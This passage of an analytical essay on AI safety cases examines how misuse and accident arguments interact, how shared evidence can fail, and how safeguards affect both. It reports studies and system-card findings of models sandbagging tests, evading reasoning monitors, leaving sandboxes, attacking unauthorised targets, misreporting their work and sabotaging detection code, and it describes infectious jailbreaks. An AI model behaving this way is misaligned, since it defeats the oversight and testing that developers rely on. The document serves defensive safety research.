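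Merging the two subjects completely also has problems. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that joint workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone in the room is competent. Security teams are often small, so they may not be able to attend as many meetings as the safety team. But teams that work in isolation discover conflicts between their requirements late, when changes cost more.

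Johnson and Kelly propose "independent co-assurance", in which the two teams work separately but exchange information at agreed points. They also want to link the teams' records, so that a change to a vulnerability's record also updates the records of related hazards. A developer could use the same method when it discovers a new jailbreak. The misuse team would repair the classifiers, and the accident team would check whether its tests of the model's good behaviour relied on the training that the jailbreak defeats.

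The 2019 paper describes expected benefits, not trial results. Johnson (2021) developed the approach in a doctoral thesis, adding an explicit argument about interaction risks and a confidence argument that accounts for how people and organisations work together. The resulting argument is close to the joint case with an interaction claim. Use of the approach is still fairly new even in engineering. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), says there is little advice on how to structure a combined argument.

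There is much more agreement that safety and security need to be considered together at some point. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed 95 safety practitioners, who tended to agree that they rarely dealt with security practitioners during assurance and that this lack of collaboration harmed their work. The survey records opinions, so it can't show how many accidents closer collaboration would have prevented.

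The comparison with AI has limits. Bloomfield and colleagues describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from its environment. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon need not damage the model. If the model helps, other people are harmed. So misuse involves a hostile outsider, as security does, but it is the environment that needs protecting, as in safety.

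Accident risk also differs from traditional safety. Johnson and Kelly say that safety engineers assume random, unintentional failures and a benevolent operator, whereas security engineers assume an intelligent attacker. An alignment team has to consider that a model might evade its monitors on purpose, so the work is more like security. The accident and misuse teams may therefore have more methods in common than safety and security engineers do, except when dealing with ordinary error.

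These differences also affect how much of the older method carries over. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly found practical challenges in moving from safety cases to security cases, and significant differences between the two fields. An AI developer can borrow the idea of linked arguments but must work out the links for its own system.

### Four relations between the arguments

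*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) classifies how safety and security interact, using four relations from earlier work. The table restates these relations for accidents and misuse.

| Relation | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Measures for one risk don't interfere with the other | Checking a new customer's identity doesn't change how often the model confuses two folders |
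| Conditional dependency | One argument holds only if something in the other holds | An internal AI agent can edit the classifiers that block weapons requests, so the misuse argument needs the agent not to weaken them |
| Mutual reinforcement | Work on one risk also reduces the other | Read-only access to hospital records stops both a hijacked model and a mistaken one from deleting them |
| Antagonism | Measures for the two risks conflict | A model trained to obey its operator more strictly is less likely to exceed its task, but more useful to a criminal operator |

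Independence here means that the measures don't interact. The two harms can still be statistically dependent. For example, doubling the number of customers could raise the chance of both misuse and accidents, even if no safeguard for one affected the other.

A bowtie diagram puts an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the hospital, the event might be the loss of patient records. Its causes could include a criminal attack and a mistaken deletion, and its consequences could include cancelled operations. Good backups limit the damage from either cause. In the case study in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, the same events led to very different results depending on how they interacted. The writer therefore has to state which relation each line between two boxes stands for.

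The writer should also state the direction of the interaction. In the example of the classifiers, a failure of alignment could undermine the misuse argument, but a failed classifier might have no effect on the model's goals. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods for analysing the two together, calls for definitions of interactions that include direction and intensity. It found that none of the methods had its own constructs for interactions, and that they instead took constructs from safety or from security and joined them afterwards. It also raises the question of who is responsible when one side depends heavily on the other, which an AI developer would have to answer before two teams could safely rely on each other's work.

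*From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found that researchers had studied how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security. For AI, the effect of safety on security may be more important, since a misaligned model could disable safeguards against misuse.

### When the two results can be added

Suppose the developer keeps the arguments apart and each team produces a probability. Let *M* be the event that the release leads to severe harm through misuse, and *A* the event that it leads to severe harm by accident. The chance of at least one of them is

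*P*(*M* or *A*) = *P*(*M*) + *P*(*A*) − *P*(*M* and *A*)

Adding the first two terms counts the cases where both happen twice, and the last term corrects for this. Since that term can't be less than zero,

*P*(*M* or *A*) ≤ *P*(*M*) + *P*(*A*)

The developer can add the probabilities of the two harms without knowing how strongly the harms are related. If both probabilities are right, the sum will never be lower than the chance that at least one of the harms occurs. It will also never be more than twice that chance, which is at least as large as the bigger of the two probabilities. The number of attackers alone may be uncertain by more than a factor of two, so a more exact estimate of the overlap would rarely be worth much effort.

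The first of two conditions is that *M* and *A* together cover every way the top claim could fail. Splitting threats by human intention helps, but a severity threshold can still create a gap. Suppose the claim concerns incidents with more than 50 deaths. A criminal's attack on a hospital kills 30 people, and a model's botched attempt to restore the hospital's systems kills another 30. If each team counts only the deaths from its own cause, neither records an incident above the threshold, although 60 people have died. Each team should therefore count all the harm from any incident to which its threats contribute.

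The other condition is that neither estimate takes the success of the other argument for granted. This is easy to get wrong. The example case for misuse safeguards described earlier assumes that the model will behave after release as it did in the tests, and supports this partly with claims about misalignment. Call that assumption *B*. If the misuse team simply accepts it, the team has estimated *P*(*M* given *B*), and the full risk is

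*P*(*M*) = *P*(*M* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) + *P*(*M* given not *B*) × *P*(not *B*)

A cautious upper limit on *P*(*M*) is *P*(*M* given *B*) + *P*(not *B*), which assumes that misuse is certain to cause severe harm if the model behaves differently. The misuse team needs the accident team to supply *P*(not *B*), and it can't use *P*(*A*) instead. A model could have a 5% chance of behaving differently after release but only a 0.1% chance of causing a severe accident, because monitors would probably stop it. The misuse team needs to use 5% unless it can show that its safeguards would still work against such a model.

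The sum can become worthless if both teams make assumptions of this kind. Suppose severe misuse and severe accidents could happen only together, perhaps because the same breakdown in monitoring would allow both. The chance of either one, given that the other doesn't happen, would then be zero. Both teams could truthfully report zero even if there were a 50% chance of both harms.

Clymer and colleagues give a rule for combining claims that avoids this circle. In the notation used here, it is

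*P*(*M* or *A*) = 1 − [1 − *P*(*A* given not *M*)] × [1 − *P*(*M*)]

The accident team may assume that no severe misuse occurs, as long as the misuse team makes no such assumption about accidents. This is slightly more permissive than asking both teams to avoid such assumptions. If the misuse case cites a claim in the accident case, that claim must not depend, even indirectly, on the misuse case, and a reviewer can check this.

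### When the arguments rest on the same assumption

Safety engineers have studied shared assumptions in what they call two-legged arguments, where two bodies of evidence support the same claim. One leg might be test results for a piece of software and the other a mathematical verification of its code. In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled such arguments with probabilities and showed that a second leg can increase confidence in a claim, but that sometimes even favourable evidence in the second leg can reduce it.

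The benefit of a second leg depends on how likely the two are to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their faults are unrelated, both are unsound only 1% of the time, but if half of each leg's 10% comes from a shared assumption, both are unsound about 5% of the time. The second leg still helps, but much less than a reader would expect from two apparently separate bodies of evidence.

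An accident argument and a misuse argument support different claims, and a safe release needs both, so they are not two legs in this sense. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one argument is unsound falls from 19% to about 15% when they share the assumption, because more of their failures coincide. Sharing an assumption therefore doesn't necessarily increase the overall risk.

It does mean that one discovery can undermine both arguments at the same time, and that success in one is less reassuring about the other than it seems. Suppose the shared assumption is that testers brought out the model's full abilities. If each team writes "assuming that the tests brought out the model's full abilities" and leaves any doubt about this out of its estimate, adding the estimates leaves it out too. With *S* for the shared assumption, the safe upper limit is

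*P*(*M* or *A*) ≤ *P*(*M* given *S*) + *P*(*A* given *S*) + *P*(not *S*)

The developer can reduce the last term only by showing that the release would probably remain safe even if the assumption were false.

The two-legged analysis applies more directly when accident and misuse safeguards are meant to back each other up. If a model might choose to help a criminal, its alignment training should stop it from offering help, and the classifiers should block the help if it tries. The developer can multiply the two failure rates to get the chance that both safeguards fail only if the failures are independent, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. If a single prompt could both change the model's behaviour and disguise its answer from the classifiers, multiplying the rates would badly understate the risk.

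### What the proposals for frontier AI include

The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues covers interactions in more detail than most. The developer first describes the "macrosystem" (all the models, software and people involved) and lists the outcomes it must prevent. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it. It then estimates the risk from each subsystem acting alone, followed by the risk from subsystems acting together.

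This approach divides the risk by system, so accidents and misuse can both appear in any part. For example, one claim is that outsiders will not steal the model's weights "without meaningful assistance from AI systems". The developer can test this claim by having auditors attack its security, while theft with a model's help is assessed by examining the model's behaviour. A writer who had separated security from alignment could easily have missed this kind of theft.

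The framework comes closest to an interaction claim in its example of a watchdog model that filters an agent's actions. The developer estimates the probability of each combination of trustworthy and untrustworthy models. For each combination, the developer assumes the worst of the untrustworthy models and the human users, as in any control argument. The table below shows the questions this would raise about a criminal customer.

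| Agent | Watchdog | What the developer has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Can the customer trick both? |
| Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Can the customer trick the agent if the watchdog lets everything through? |
| Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Can the agent and the customer together get past the watchdog? |
| Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy | Does anything else stop them? |

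An ordinary misuse test covers only the first row, and usually without saying so.

Clymer and colleagues also consider misuse that leads to misalignment. In an "infectious jailbreak", an attacker's prompt makes one model pass the prompt on to others. They think this would be most dangerous if the infected models hid their misalignment until they had a good opportunity to misbehave. The developer could argue that attackers can't experiment enough to find such a prompt, that different models have different weaknesses, that the developer restricts communication between models, or that it could quarantine infected models in time.

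The framework links misuse to misalignment in several places, but it makes no general claim that the two arguments can be combined. Its last step covers interactions between subsystems. A mistake in the developer's testing methods could affect the estimates for every subsystem even if none of them interact, so the developer would have to look for such mistakes separately.

Feakins and colleagues use the simpler joint structure in their diagram. Its top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to have the aims its developer wants. The argument about each event covers controls during development, during deployment and after deployment. As they describe the diagram, the two branches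 meet only at the top goal, and no claim links them.

The diagram is an illustration, and Feakins and colleagues say they chose two of many possible hazardous events. Even so, their discussion of risk reduction connects the two branches in a way that an interaction claim would have made explicit. They suggest using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, to catch harmful weapons requests that other training has missed. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the same technique reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the training mainly taught models to recognise tests, both branches would lose some of their support.

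They do mention one side effect that involves both misuse risk and accident risk. Training on human ratings could make a model less willing to give dangerous answers but more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer might choose to accept that trade-off. This is a small example of antagonism, and the developer can make the choice openly only if the safety case connects the two effects.

### How far to separate the work

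There are good reasons for different people to build the misuse and accident arguments. A virologist can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, but may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. The evidence also takes different forms. Johnson and Kelly argue that a single measure of risk for safety and security would discard too much information about uncertainty. A safety case can't simply combine a misuse estimate in deaths per year with an accident rating of "very low", and requiring the accident team to give a precise number could make its argument look stronger than it is.

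The need for secrecy is perhaps the best reason for separate documents. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers treat hiding information as a legitimate protection. Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses. A misuse case may contain working jailbreaks and detailed questions about weapons. If the developer restricted access to a joint document, outside researchers would be unable to criticise the accident argument. But the accident argument also contains sensitive information, such as where monitoring is weak, so the developer can't just publish one case and restrict the other.

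Arguing both accident risk and misuse risk does not require two top claims. With separate cases, two teams could each meet their own acceptance criterion while the total risk was higher than the developer would have accepted. They could also depend on the same tests without knowing it, or each leave a borderline threat for the other to address. Feakins and colleagues object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because it breaks up a process whose parts affect one another. That objection applies at least as well to separate accident and misuse cases for one model.

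How much work the interaction claim needs depends on the system. A model that only answers questions, with no tools and no access to the developer's computers, can't delete records or edit its own classifiers. For such a model, two largely separate arguments under one top claim may be enough, once someone has checked the assumptions behind both. An agent that writes the developer's code, monitors other models and serves customers has many more ways to affect both arguments. If the developer releases such an agent without an interaction claim, reviewers have to trust that someone has checked for these effects.

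For most capable models, then, the sensible choice is probably two teams, one top claim and an explicit interaction claim. The teams could exchange information at four points:

1. When they have sorted the threats, they agree which team will cover each borderline one.
2. Before either team runs its main tests, each lists the claims it needs from the other, and they remove any circles.
3. Before either team writes its conclusion, each reports how likely those claims are to be false.
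4. When a jailbreak, an incident or a change to the model affects one argument, that team tells the other without waiting for the next scheduled exchange.

If evidence is too sensitive for the two teams to share, a few people with access to both teams' evidence can check it and tell each team only what it needs to know. One of them should be responsible for the interaction claim and have the authority to delay the release if that claim fails. Otherwise, each team could finish its own work on time and have little reason to reopen it because of a problem in the other team's work.

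## Checking the evidence that both arguments rest on

Anyone supporting the interaction claim first needs to know what the two arguments have in common. Assumptions that neither team wrote down are harder to find than capability tests that both teams cite. The most common such assumption is that the model is honest. Test results can be misleading if the model held back, behaved better than it would with real customers, or wrote out reasoning that hid what it was doing.

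### How to find shared evidence

1. List the evidence under each argument, down to the particular test, model version, grader and monitor.
2. Mark every item that appears under both arguments, and every item that would lose its value if the model were deceiving its testers.
3. Suppose that each marked item is false, one at a time, and write down what happens to each argument.
4. Look for evidence that would hold up even then. If there isn't any, add the chance that the item is false to the total risk as a separate term.

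An item of evidence that depends on the model's honesty needs a mark even if only one team uses it. An example is a biology test that appears only in the misuse argument.

| Shared assumption | Effect on the misuse argument if false | Effect on the accident argument if false |
|---|---|---|
| The model did its best in capability tests | Attackers could get more help than the tests suggest | A misaligned model could do more than the tests suggest |
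| The model behaves the same when it suspects a test | It may help criminals more often than it did in testing | It may exceed its task more often than it did in testing |
| Monitors can detect unwanted behaviour | Attackers can work through the model for longer | Sabotage is more likely to go unnoticed |
| AI models that grade, monitor and write code are reliable | Jailbreak scores and classifiers may be wrong | Alignment scores and alerts may be wrong |
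| Training on one task leaves other behaviour alone | Earlier refusal tests may no longer apply | Earlier alignment tests may no longer apply |

### Capability tests and sandbagging

If a model sandbags on a weapons test, the misuse team may conclude that the model can't help an attacker. The inability argument then fails because of misalignment, which the accident team studies.

During the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw modest drops on two tests of CBRN capability. It could not explain them but did not believe sandbagging was the cause. Sandbagging is unlikely in mathematics and software engineering because Anthropic had trained the model to do well on similar tasks. Anthropic found sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability, and considered it unlikely there partly because it did not expect the model to have dangerous goals. A misuse team that dismissed sandbagging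 as the cause of a low biology score because it did not expect dangerous goals would be relying on the accident argument.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, when prompted or trained to do so. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover abilities hidden in this way. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful check for hidden abilities, though it might work less well on a model that hides them without being prompted or trained to.

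Anthropic repeated SHADE-Arena with a version of Claude Mythos Preview that it had trained to refuse less. This version didn't attempt the secret task more often or succeed more often, so refusals probably weren't lowering the score. Fine-tuning the model for the task could help rule out deliberate underperformance, but training it directly against a monitor could make it better at keeping secrets than it would be in real use.

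More recent models can also conceal sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to underperform, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The model was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. But when a developer's monitors find no sandbagging, that is no longer strong evidence that there is none.

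The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to interpret for this reason. Zvi notes that its scores on OpenAI's High-level tests fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra's, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another group, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. Zvi's best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and, deliberately or not, did worse on them. Differences between the tests could also produce this pattern, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

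A developer can get more independent evidence by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small number of worked answers. If the copy's score rises much more than so little training should produce, the model probably had the ability already. The developer can also compare results on dangerous and harmless tasks. If a model answers 80% of difficult questions about harmless microbes but only 45% of equally difficult ones about dangerous microbes, the developer should explain the gap before relying on the lower figure. Testing a low-refusal copy would show how much of the gap comes from refusals.

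### Evaluation awareness

Testers can look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by examining the model's internals with interpretability tools. To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, they have to add or suppress the signs of a test and see how the behaviour changes.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research searched GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made.

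| Model | What testers counted | Rate | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks where its reasoning showed awareness | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples in Apollo's tests where its reasoning showed awareness, at very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

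OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods differ too much to compare GPT-6 Astra with Mythos 5.2, but both companies' models are becoming more aware. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

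OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

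Apollo was more cautious about its own results. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the high rate of awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo did not think low rates of misbehaviour were much evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

In September 2025, Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Awareness of being tested therefore seemed to account for part of the improvement in alignment.

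The effect on misuse may be just as important. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse or harmful instructions. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 6%, but attackers whose requests don't make it suspect a test will succeed 10% of the time.

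A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly decided that real systems were fake, so a developer can't dismiss the result just because Astra may have recognized the simulation.

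In results for the newest Claude models, awareness is hard to separate from real improvement. Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model). Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, with a lower awareness score, so awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

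An outsider, peralice, did measure the effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). In a honeypot, a test that offers the model a tempting chance to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Anthropic could easily run the same comparison across its own tests.

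For both arguments, developers should run the most important tests with and without signs of testing and report the difference. Anthropic did this with internal signs for most of the tests that its Opus 4.6 argument relied on. Records of real use would be more independent still. OpenAI partly does this by replaying real tasks with a new model. When a judge model had to pick out the genuine transcript, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing much more often than the reasoning in the original traffic (9.6% against 0.76%), although several different models had produced that traffic.

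### Monitorability

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it is better at evading monitoring when testers instruct it to.

OpenAI also used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well models control what they write in their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed instructions to change it 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before, measured by the time a person would need.

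More reassuringly, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning, but the tenfold increase means there are more of these tasks.

Without access to the model's reasoning, it is harder to distinguish sabotage from failure in the accident argument. OpenAI thinks a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Sandbagging on safety research is harder to recognise from actions alone. The misuse argument has a similar problem when attackers split a project into innocent-looking jobs, because the model's reasoning might reveal how the jobs fit together when no single request does.

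The decline also weakens part of OpenAI's evidence about alignment. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the coding simulation from the model's reasoning, so some of the drop from 73 severe flags to 34 could have come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. Yet OpenAI cites Astra's better alignment results as its reason for confidence in releasing the model despite the decline. A reviewer should give more weight to tests that count actions. In one of these, a second model blocked a command it considered unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never tried.

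According to Zvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Sources that the model can't control through what it writes, such as system logs it has no permission to edit, would provide more independent evidence. A developer can also test how well its monitors work without access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI has trained classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but a study listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases* found that a model's reasoning about monitoring and rewards appears to draw on several overlapping processes. A classifier that detects one of them could miss the others. Strict limits on what a model can access don't require anyone to read its reasoning, so they could support both arguments even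 if monitorability continues to decline.

### AI models that run the checks

In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to check a sample of the coding actions that its staff's AI agents took. Opus 4.5 raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filtered out common false alarms and summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

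On a set of 187 synthetic attacks, the supervisor caught 91%. Anthropic had not evaluated the filter, so how well the whole system performed was unknown. If the filter wrongly discarded a fifth of the real problems, about 73% would reach the researcher. A misuse team that uses AI models to grade jailbreaks or filter alerts has to make the same calculation.

Anthropic considered it unlikely that Claude models were helping one another to hide misalignment. Researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts, including some chosen without using the models' scores, and found few important problems that the models had missed. They also ran small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in those tests, and the researchers read only a handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts.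 Closely related models could also share a weakness without colluding, such as accepting the same misleading answer.

Human reviewers can still be misled. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tests, the model appeared to almost never cheat on most of them. The grader had flagged some runs, but after skimming them peralice suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had falsely described the numbers in its own code. A reviewer who relied on the model's account would have wrongly concluded that the grader was mistaken.

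AI models also write code for tests and safeguards. Zvi quotes OpenAI's concern that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, undermining the safety measures for later models. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Suppose a model repairs the software that both teams use to run their tests and doesn't mention that the new version drops any run that crashes. If misbehaving runs crash more often, the refusal and alignment scores will improve even though the tested model is no safer.

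A developer can reduce this dependence by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the graders catch, or by having people rerun a random sample of tests. It could also use graders from another company. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models. Those models were already public, so a release case would need such an exchange to happen before release.

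### Findings that belong in the other argument

Anthropic's sabotage report includes the finding, mentioned earlier, that Opus 4.6 was more susceptible to misuse in computer-use settings. It also contains evidence about misuse through the API. Anthropic removed a feature that let developers write the beginning of the model's answer, because the feature had been a significant route to misuse in earlier models. Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to a related method, though less so than other models.

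In another test from the same report, the testers placed Opus 4.6 in a simulation with several participants and told it to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. It was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. Anthropic lists this as an alignment finding, but the misuse team needs it too, because a fraudster could give a model the same instruction.

Cybersecurity tests can give the accident team useful evidence. ExploitGym is a set of capture-the-flag exercises that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned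 problem 1.3% of the time. The same runs measured both cyber skill and whether the model stayed within its permissions. OpenAI cautions that the runs involved only two planted services and provide limited evidence about other tasks.

To avoid losing such findings, whoever runs a test should record which argument each result affects, whatever the test was originally for.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

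A developer may also overlook that training a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave almost none. The broad misalignment didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

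Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers also found it after reinforcement learning, and largely reversed it with a few hundred harmless examples.

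Reward hacking can have a similar result. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. Anthropic describes the model's bad behaviour as inconsistent between settings, and more like a general tendency to misbehave than the pursuit of a coherent hidden goal. One remedy is "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. Anthropic used this in the highest-risk parts of Opus 4.6's training.

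These findings matter to both arguments because a model can pass one team's tests and fail the other's. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still refused direct harmful requests more often than a jailbroken model did. A misuse team that tested only refusals could therefore miss broad misalignment. A developer that fine-tunes a version for vetted customers should rerun both teams' tests on it, including some unrelated to the new training.

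Monitoring the training data provides another check. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its training monitor on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and the monitor reliably detected all of them. But Anthropic thinks the model's most concerning behaviour in early use came mainly from accidental generalisation, which it would not have expected to see directly in the training data. Testing the model on unfamiliar tasks and closely watching its early use provide more independent evidence, since neither requires the developer to know in advance which training examples are dangerous.

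## Checking how safeguards for one risk affect the other

A safeguard can matter to both arguments, just as a piece of evidence can. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, a developer has to switch off the classifiers that block such work. Those classifiers are meant to stop criminals, but they may also stop an attack that nobody asked for. A misuse team thinking only about criminals might see no harm in turning them off for a closed test. When OpenAI ran a test of this kind in July 2026, its models broke into another company's systems.

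### Recording what each safeguard does

The writer needs a list of the safeguards and of the settings in which the model runs, such as the public product, the version for vetted customers, staff use and the developer's own tests. For each safeguard:

1. Record whether it lowers, raises or doesn't change accident risk, do the same for misuse risk, and note the evidence. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry.
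2. Suppose that it is off while everything else stays on, and record what happens to each risk.
3. Find out which other safeguards go off with it in practice, and record the effect of losing them all.
4. For each setting where it is off, write down what replaces it and who can stop the model.

Six safeguards can be on or off in 64 combinations, but a developer will probably use only a few of those combinations. It should check each one as a whole, because losing two safeguards can be much worse than losing either alone. For example, Anthropic's contractor setting disabled both the weapons classifiers and their records.

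| Safeguard | Accident risk when on | Misuse risk when on | Accident risk when off | Misuse risk when off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Lower if the model also declines harmful steps that it thinks of itself | Lower, except against jailbreaks and disguised requests | May rise, depending on the task | Rises sharply, since the model helps anyone who asks |
| Classifiers | Lower if they check the model's actions as well as users' requests | Lower | Unrequested attacks can go ahead | An attacker only has to get past the refusals |
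| Activity monitoring | Lower if someone can stop the model in time | Lower, though some requests succeed before a ban | Errors and sabotage last longer | Attackers can keep trying without being noticed |
| Sandboxing | Lower, because the model can reach less | Lower for attacks the model carries out, unchanged for advice | Errors reach real systems | A criminal's agent reaches real targets |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Lower overall with fewer users, but possibly higher per use | Lower, except from insiders and stolen accounts | More users and more unfamiliar settings | Anyone can try |
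| Weight security | Lower, because the model can't easily copy itself out | Lower, because a thief can't run the model | The developer can't shut down an escaped copy | A stolen copy has none of the developer's other protections |

These entries are starting points, and each developer has to test them on its own model. For example, Anthropic's low-refusal version of Mythos Preview was no more likely to attempt secret side tasks, but refusals might still prevent other accidents, such as an attack on the wrong network.

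Vetting reduces accident risk less than misuse risk, because it checks what a person intends and accidents don't require bad intentions. Suppose the hospital hires a vetted security firm to test its network, and the developer turns off the cyber classifiers for that firm. The firm is honest, so misuse risk stays low. But if the model finds that the quickest way in is through the hospital's software supplier, it may attack the supplier too. The accident team therefore has to know which safeguards the developer relaxes for vetted customers.

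### How OpenAI's four layers reinforce each other

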